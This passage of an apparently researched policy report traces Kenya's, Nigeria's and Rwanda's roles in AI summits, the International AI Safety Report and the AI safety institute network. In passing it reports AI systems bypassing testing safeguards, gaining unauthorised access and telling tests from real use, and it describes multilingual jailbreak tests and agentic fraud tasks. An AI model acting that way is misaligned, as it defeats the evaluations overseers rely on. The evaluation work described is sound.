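A much smaller sum, $7.5 million over three years, was closer to being spent. It backs an agreement Ingabire signed with the Gates Foundation for a Rwandan centre to expand the use of AI in health, farming and education. African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* reported the agreement and some doubts about the wider plan. Darlington Akogo, who runs an AI company in Ghana and attended the summit, said participants had identified computing as Africa's biggest challenge. Menzi Ndhlovu, a political analyst in Cape Town, asked whether countries still short of telephone and electricity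 infrastructure had the capacity to focus on AI.

An opinion article published the following week, People Daily's *Why Kenya’s decision not to sign Africa’s AI Declaration is risky*, stated that more than 30 countries had signed and that Kenya had not. It quoted Amos Kiptoo Kosgei, head of ICT at Kenya's data protection office, who said the country's position was "still undergoing inter-ministerial review" and that alignment with national development plans had to come first. One of the author's guesses, that Kenya was waiting to finish its national AI strategy, was wrong because the government had launched the strategy in March. Etyang (2025), in *Mudavadi*, reported that Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's Prime Cabinet Secretary and its representative in Kigali, was already citing the published strategy there to support his message.

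The published list of signatories includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. It has 54 entries: the African Union, Smart Africa and 52 countries, which are all the African members of the United Nations except Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CIL, a centre for international law in Singapore, gives the same total (CIL, 2025).

The list is better evidence than the article, so Kenya should count as a signatory. Kosgei may have been describing a delay before Kenya joined after the summit. The article's lower count would fit this, but no source gives a date for Kenya's signature. The list also doesn't show who signed for each country.

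Whatever the paperwork shows, Kenya did attend. According to the People Daily article itself, Mudavadi was in Kigali with John Tanui, a principal secretary, and other ICT officials. NACOSTI's *Kenya to take lead in ethical, inclusive and innovation driven AI adoption* (2025) reports that Mudavadi presented Kenya as a future leader in AI research and application, and said it also wanted its AI systems to be secure.

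### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in the main series, the first held in the Global South. Kenya and Rwanda endorsed its declaration, but Nigeria is not on the list of 92 endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

No explanation for Nigeria's absence seems to be public. Nigeria probably did not object to the text, which favours wider access to AI and more training, both of which Bosun Tijani has sought for the country. South Africa, another signatory of the Paris Statement, is also absent. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, so Nigeria may simply not have completed its endorsement.

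The New Delhi Declaration commits its endorsers to very little. They "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses and a set of principles for retraining workers, all voluntary. One short section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. The word "safety" does not appear in the text. This may have made the declaration easier to accept, and Britain, China and the United States all endorsed it. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

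The text only partly matches the global compact that Ingabire had described on a panel that month. It stresses sovereignty and lets each country adapt the tools it describes, which leaves room for national circumstances, as she wanted. But it contains none of the shared, non-negotiable standards she had in mind.

### The statements on frontier AI in late 2026

Kenya hosted the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026. According to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026), leaders there adopted a "third path" for AI and digital technology, intended to reduce Africa's dependence on a few global technology powers. Ndege (2026), in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*, saw this as part of a wider change. A few years earlier, African AI policy had been mostly about ethics, digital literacy and support for startups, but governments were now discussing cloud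 infrastructure, control of data and regional computing capacity.

Four months later, on 21 September 2026, President William Ruto of Kenya was one of 22 leaders and ministers who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa was the only other African signatory at the launch. No Nigerian or Rwandan leader was on the list, though it remained open to more signatories.

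The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that countries in every region had access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

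This goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories encouraged developers to test their models but did not ask for compulsory testing or a new institution. The Call is still a political statement and changes no Kenyan law. But by signing it, President Ruto publicly acknowledged the dangers of frontier models, which none of the three ministers had discussed in their known statements from November 2023. The Call also addresses Kenya's older concern about unequal access to AI, because it asks governments to manage the risks without widening that gap.

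None of the three countries was among the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. All of those governments except France had been represented among the signatories of the September call. Both the Canadian text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cite that earlier call as groundwork.

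The Paris Call's signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda did not sign, but they might still benefit, since governments outside the group could use such a repository. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA had criticised the Call for lacking teeth. Only six governments were on the original list and others could still endorse the Call, so the three countries' absence is weak evidence of their views.

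The table shows which statements each country joined. For the two calls of late 2026, it reflects the signatories at launch.

| Statement | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Africa Declaration on AI, April 2025 | Yes, though one article disputes it | Yes | Yes |
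| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | No | No | No |

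## What part have they had in the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes?

Two longer-running projects grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each gained a seat on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI. Kenya also joined an international network of government bodies that test AI models, and has done technical work as a member.

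### How Bletchley led to the Report

On the second day at Bletchley, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, in line with the Declaration's aim of a shared understanding of the risks. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that the report would summarise existing research, but would not produce new research or recommend policies.

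An Expert Advisory Panel drawn from the countries attending the summit and "other partner countries" would advise Bengio. A roundtable led by Michelle Donelan concluded that governments should nominate its members, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government published the rules in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each nation that had been at Bletchley got one seat, whether or not it had shown any expertise in AI, and its government chose who filled it.

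The first panel had members from 30 countries: the 28 that originally agreed the Declaration, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them, because Britain had invited no other African governments to the summit.

Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, while Bengio chooses the writers and decides the scope and final wording. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix, but they cannot block the text. The UK government's press release announcing the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, blurred the distinction between commenting and writing by stating that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in" writing the report. A note in the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more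 exact, explaining that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy.

Members must also "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government notice listing the panel.

### The nominees

Nigeria and Rwanda kept the same nominees across the published lists, while Kenya changed its nominee twice.

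| List | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Mary Kerema, ICT ministry (marked "Interim") | Olubunmi Ajala, digital economy ministry | Crystal Rugege, National Center for AI and Innovation Policy |
| First full report, January 2025 | Nusu Mwamanzi, ICT ministry | Ajala, digital economy ministry | Rugege, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
| Panel list, July 2025, during work on the 2026 report | Kerema, deputy director of ICT at the ministry | Ajala, technical adviser to the minister | Rugege, managing director of the centre |

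The first two rows come from the contributor pages of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The contributor pages of the 2026 edition list the nominating countries and refer readers to a website for the names. The British list of July 2025 is good evidence of who served on that edition, though a government could have changed its nominee in the seven months before publication. The list also has at least one mistake, giving South Korea's nominee the same job title as Ajala.

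Kenya and Nigeria nominated officials from the ministries responsible for AI policy. Rwanda's nominee, Rugege, works for the technology policy centre that later co-hosted the Kigali summit. Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated academics. A ministry official is well placed to bring the findings into government but perhaps less able to challenge a technical chapter. The three nominees' comments on the drafts are not public, so no passage can be credited to them.

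All three countries remained on the panel for the 2026 edition. The United States, which had nominated someone for both earlier reports, is not on that edition's list of 29 countries.

Other African experts contributed outside the panel. Olubayo Adekanmbi of Data Science Nigeria was a Senior Adviser to the interim and January 2025 reports. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, was a Senior Adviser to the January 2025 and 2026 reports. Senior Advisers review drafts, as panel members do, but Bengio appoints them and they do not represent governments. Chinasa Okolo, who has criticised the Western focus of much AI safety work, was a member of the writing group for the first two reports.

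The 2026 edition also had more reviewers from the region, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the company Qhala, both from Kenya, and the Certa Foundation and the language technology company Digital Umuganda, both from Rwanda. Of these four, only the Certa Foundation had reviewed the January 2025 edition.

### What the Report covers

The first two reports came closer than the third to the concerns the African ministers raised in 2023. Both included a section on the global AI divide under "systemic risks", alongside sections on market concentration and privacy. In the January 2025 edition, the section on the divide focused on research and development, so Bengio's team was treating the concentration of AI work in a few countries as a risk in its own right.

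For 2026 the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. The table of contents also no longer has a section on the global divide, and lists only labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. The team narrowed the scope to complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, which takes a broader view. The change moves the report away from the questions of local capacity that Paula Ingabire and Bosun Tijani stress and towards the narrow agenda the British first planned for Bletchley.

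The 2026 edition still finds inequality in AI use. It reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This is a broad regional estimate, not a figure for Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing resources they need.

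A country that uses little AI can still be harmed by its misuse, since attackers can operate from anywhere. The 2026 edition reports growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A government that only receives the results of tests done elsewhere has little chance of finding a problem the original testers missed.

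AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* groups risks under malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects, as the Report does. It applies these categories to African conditions, with examples such as deepfakes in elections, health tools trained on Western data and job losses in outsourced business services. It names Kenya and Rwanda among only five African states with meaningful activity on AI safety. It does not include Nigeria, although Nigeria has a seat on the panel.

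### The Report at Daystar University

In September 2026, policymakers and academics met at Daystar University in Kenya to discuss AI policy and hear the main findings of the Report's 2026 edition. Carina Prunkl, one of the edition's two lead writers, took part, and the British High Commissioner spoke about cooperation between Kenya and Britain on AI safety.

Laban Ayiro, the university's vice chancellor, called AI safety a universal concern and named misuse, malfunctions, job losses and threats to human autonomy among the risks, a list that closely follows the Report's own categories. He also wanted the government to involve private universities in AI research and to consult people who understood the subject. He said a hall full of people without that knowledge would give "obvious answers". Emmanuel Kata, who spoke for the government, said public consultation on Kenya's draft AI policy had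 yet to begin, although the ministry had invited comments on a draft in July.

The Standard's report on the meeting does not mention Mary Kerema, Kenya's panel member, so it is unclear whether she was involved. It also presents the International AI Safety Report's cautious estimate of AI use as a flat statement that rates across Africa, Asia and Latin America are below 10%. It is unclear whether Nigeria or Rwanda has held a similar event.

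### Kenya joins the network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the network as building on the Seoul Statement of Intent. Kenya is the only one of the ten that had not joined the Seoul statement, and it is unclear why Kenya was invited.

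Philip Thigo, whose role at Bletchley had been ambiguous, officially represented Kenya at the launch as special envoy on technology. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quotes him calling Kenya a "founding member", which is accurate. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that the two days of technical talks covered AI-generated content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses).

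Joining the network brought Kenya into the kind of testing work that none of the three countries had taken part in at Bletchley. The network has since published three joint tests.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test, a pilot from November 2024, on the model Llama 3.1 405B. It did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, one of Nigeria's main languages. The published account names only the three lead institutes, so any Kenyan contribution is undocumented.

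In the second test, from February 2025, Kenya's team checked AI models' answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis of them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested whether safeguards hold up in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 English prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two publicly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the institutes checked its judgements in their own languages.

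Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. They also produced more invented or garbled text than in better-resourced languages. Adan and colleagues report that the gap between the two models in Kiswahili reached 31 percentage points. These results are preliminary because the institutes ran each language only once and had few people to check the answers.

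Kenya did more in the third test, from July 2025, which covered AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). Its team created ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents needed. France was the only other country outside the two leads, Singapore and Britain, to contribute new tasks. The Kenyans also translated test material, checked results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Their Kiswahili section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes scenarios with openly malicious users, well-meaning users who give ambiguous or risky instructions, and well-meaning users whose requests become dangerous if an agent carries them out carelessly.

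This third test gives the best evidence that Kenyan participation is useful. Ratings from the models used as judges differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. In most risk categories, the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied only on automated scores would measure safety in Kiswahili less accurately, and would need fluent speakers to find the errors. Kiswahili is also commonly used in Rwanda, so the work may have some value there too, although Rwanda is not a member of the network.

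### How independent is Kenya's work?

There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. Singapore ran the Kenyan team's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues therefore classify Kenya's part in both later tests as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants contribute labour, data or limited design while others control the framework and the computing. They argue that more resources on the same terms would not solve this. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test.

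The label seems harsh in some respects. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of both reports and wrote their own findings on Kiswahili. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, and Adan and colleagues accept that either country may have chosen to specialise. Permission is also unlikely to be the main obstacle to repeating the language test, because Singapore's testing software is open source, the institutes published the prompts and scoring measures, and both models are available to download. Kenya would still need computing power and people to run the tests.

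It is less clear whether Kenya has a fully working AI safety institute. The joint reports refer to "Kenya AISI", but membership of the network is weak evidence because it also admits "government mandated offices". Adan and colleagues credit the Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but cite no source for this, and they found no public record that it has its own computing resources. Its budget and legal basis do not seem to be public either. Adan and colleagues estimate that four Kenyans contributed to each of the two later reports, compared with 12 people from Singapore. The evidence suggests a small working team with expertise in language and fraud, but does not yet show that the institute can test advanced models by itself.

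The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) became its coordinator and described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The ten members stayed the same, and Kenya is still the only African member.

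Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists three follow-up articles, from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. None is from Kenya, but the French article covers a problem familiar in Kenya, which is what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are limited. It advises starting with light tests and testing further only where those find something.
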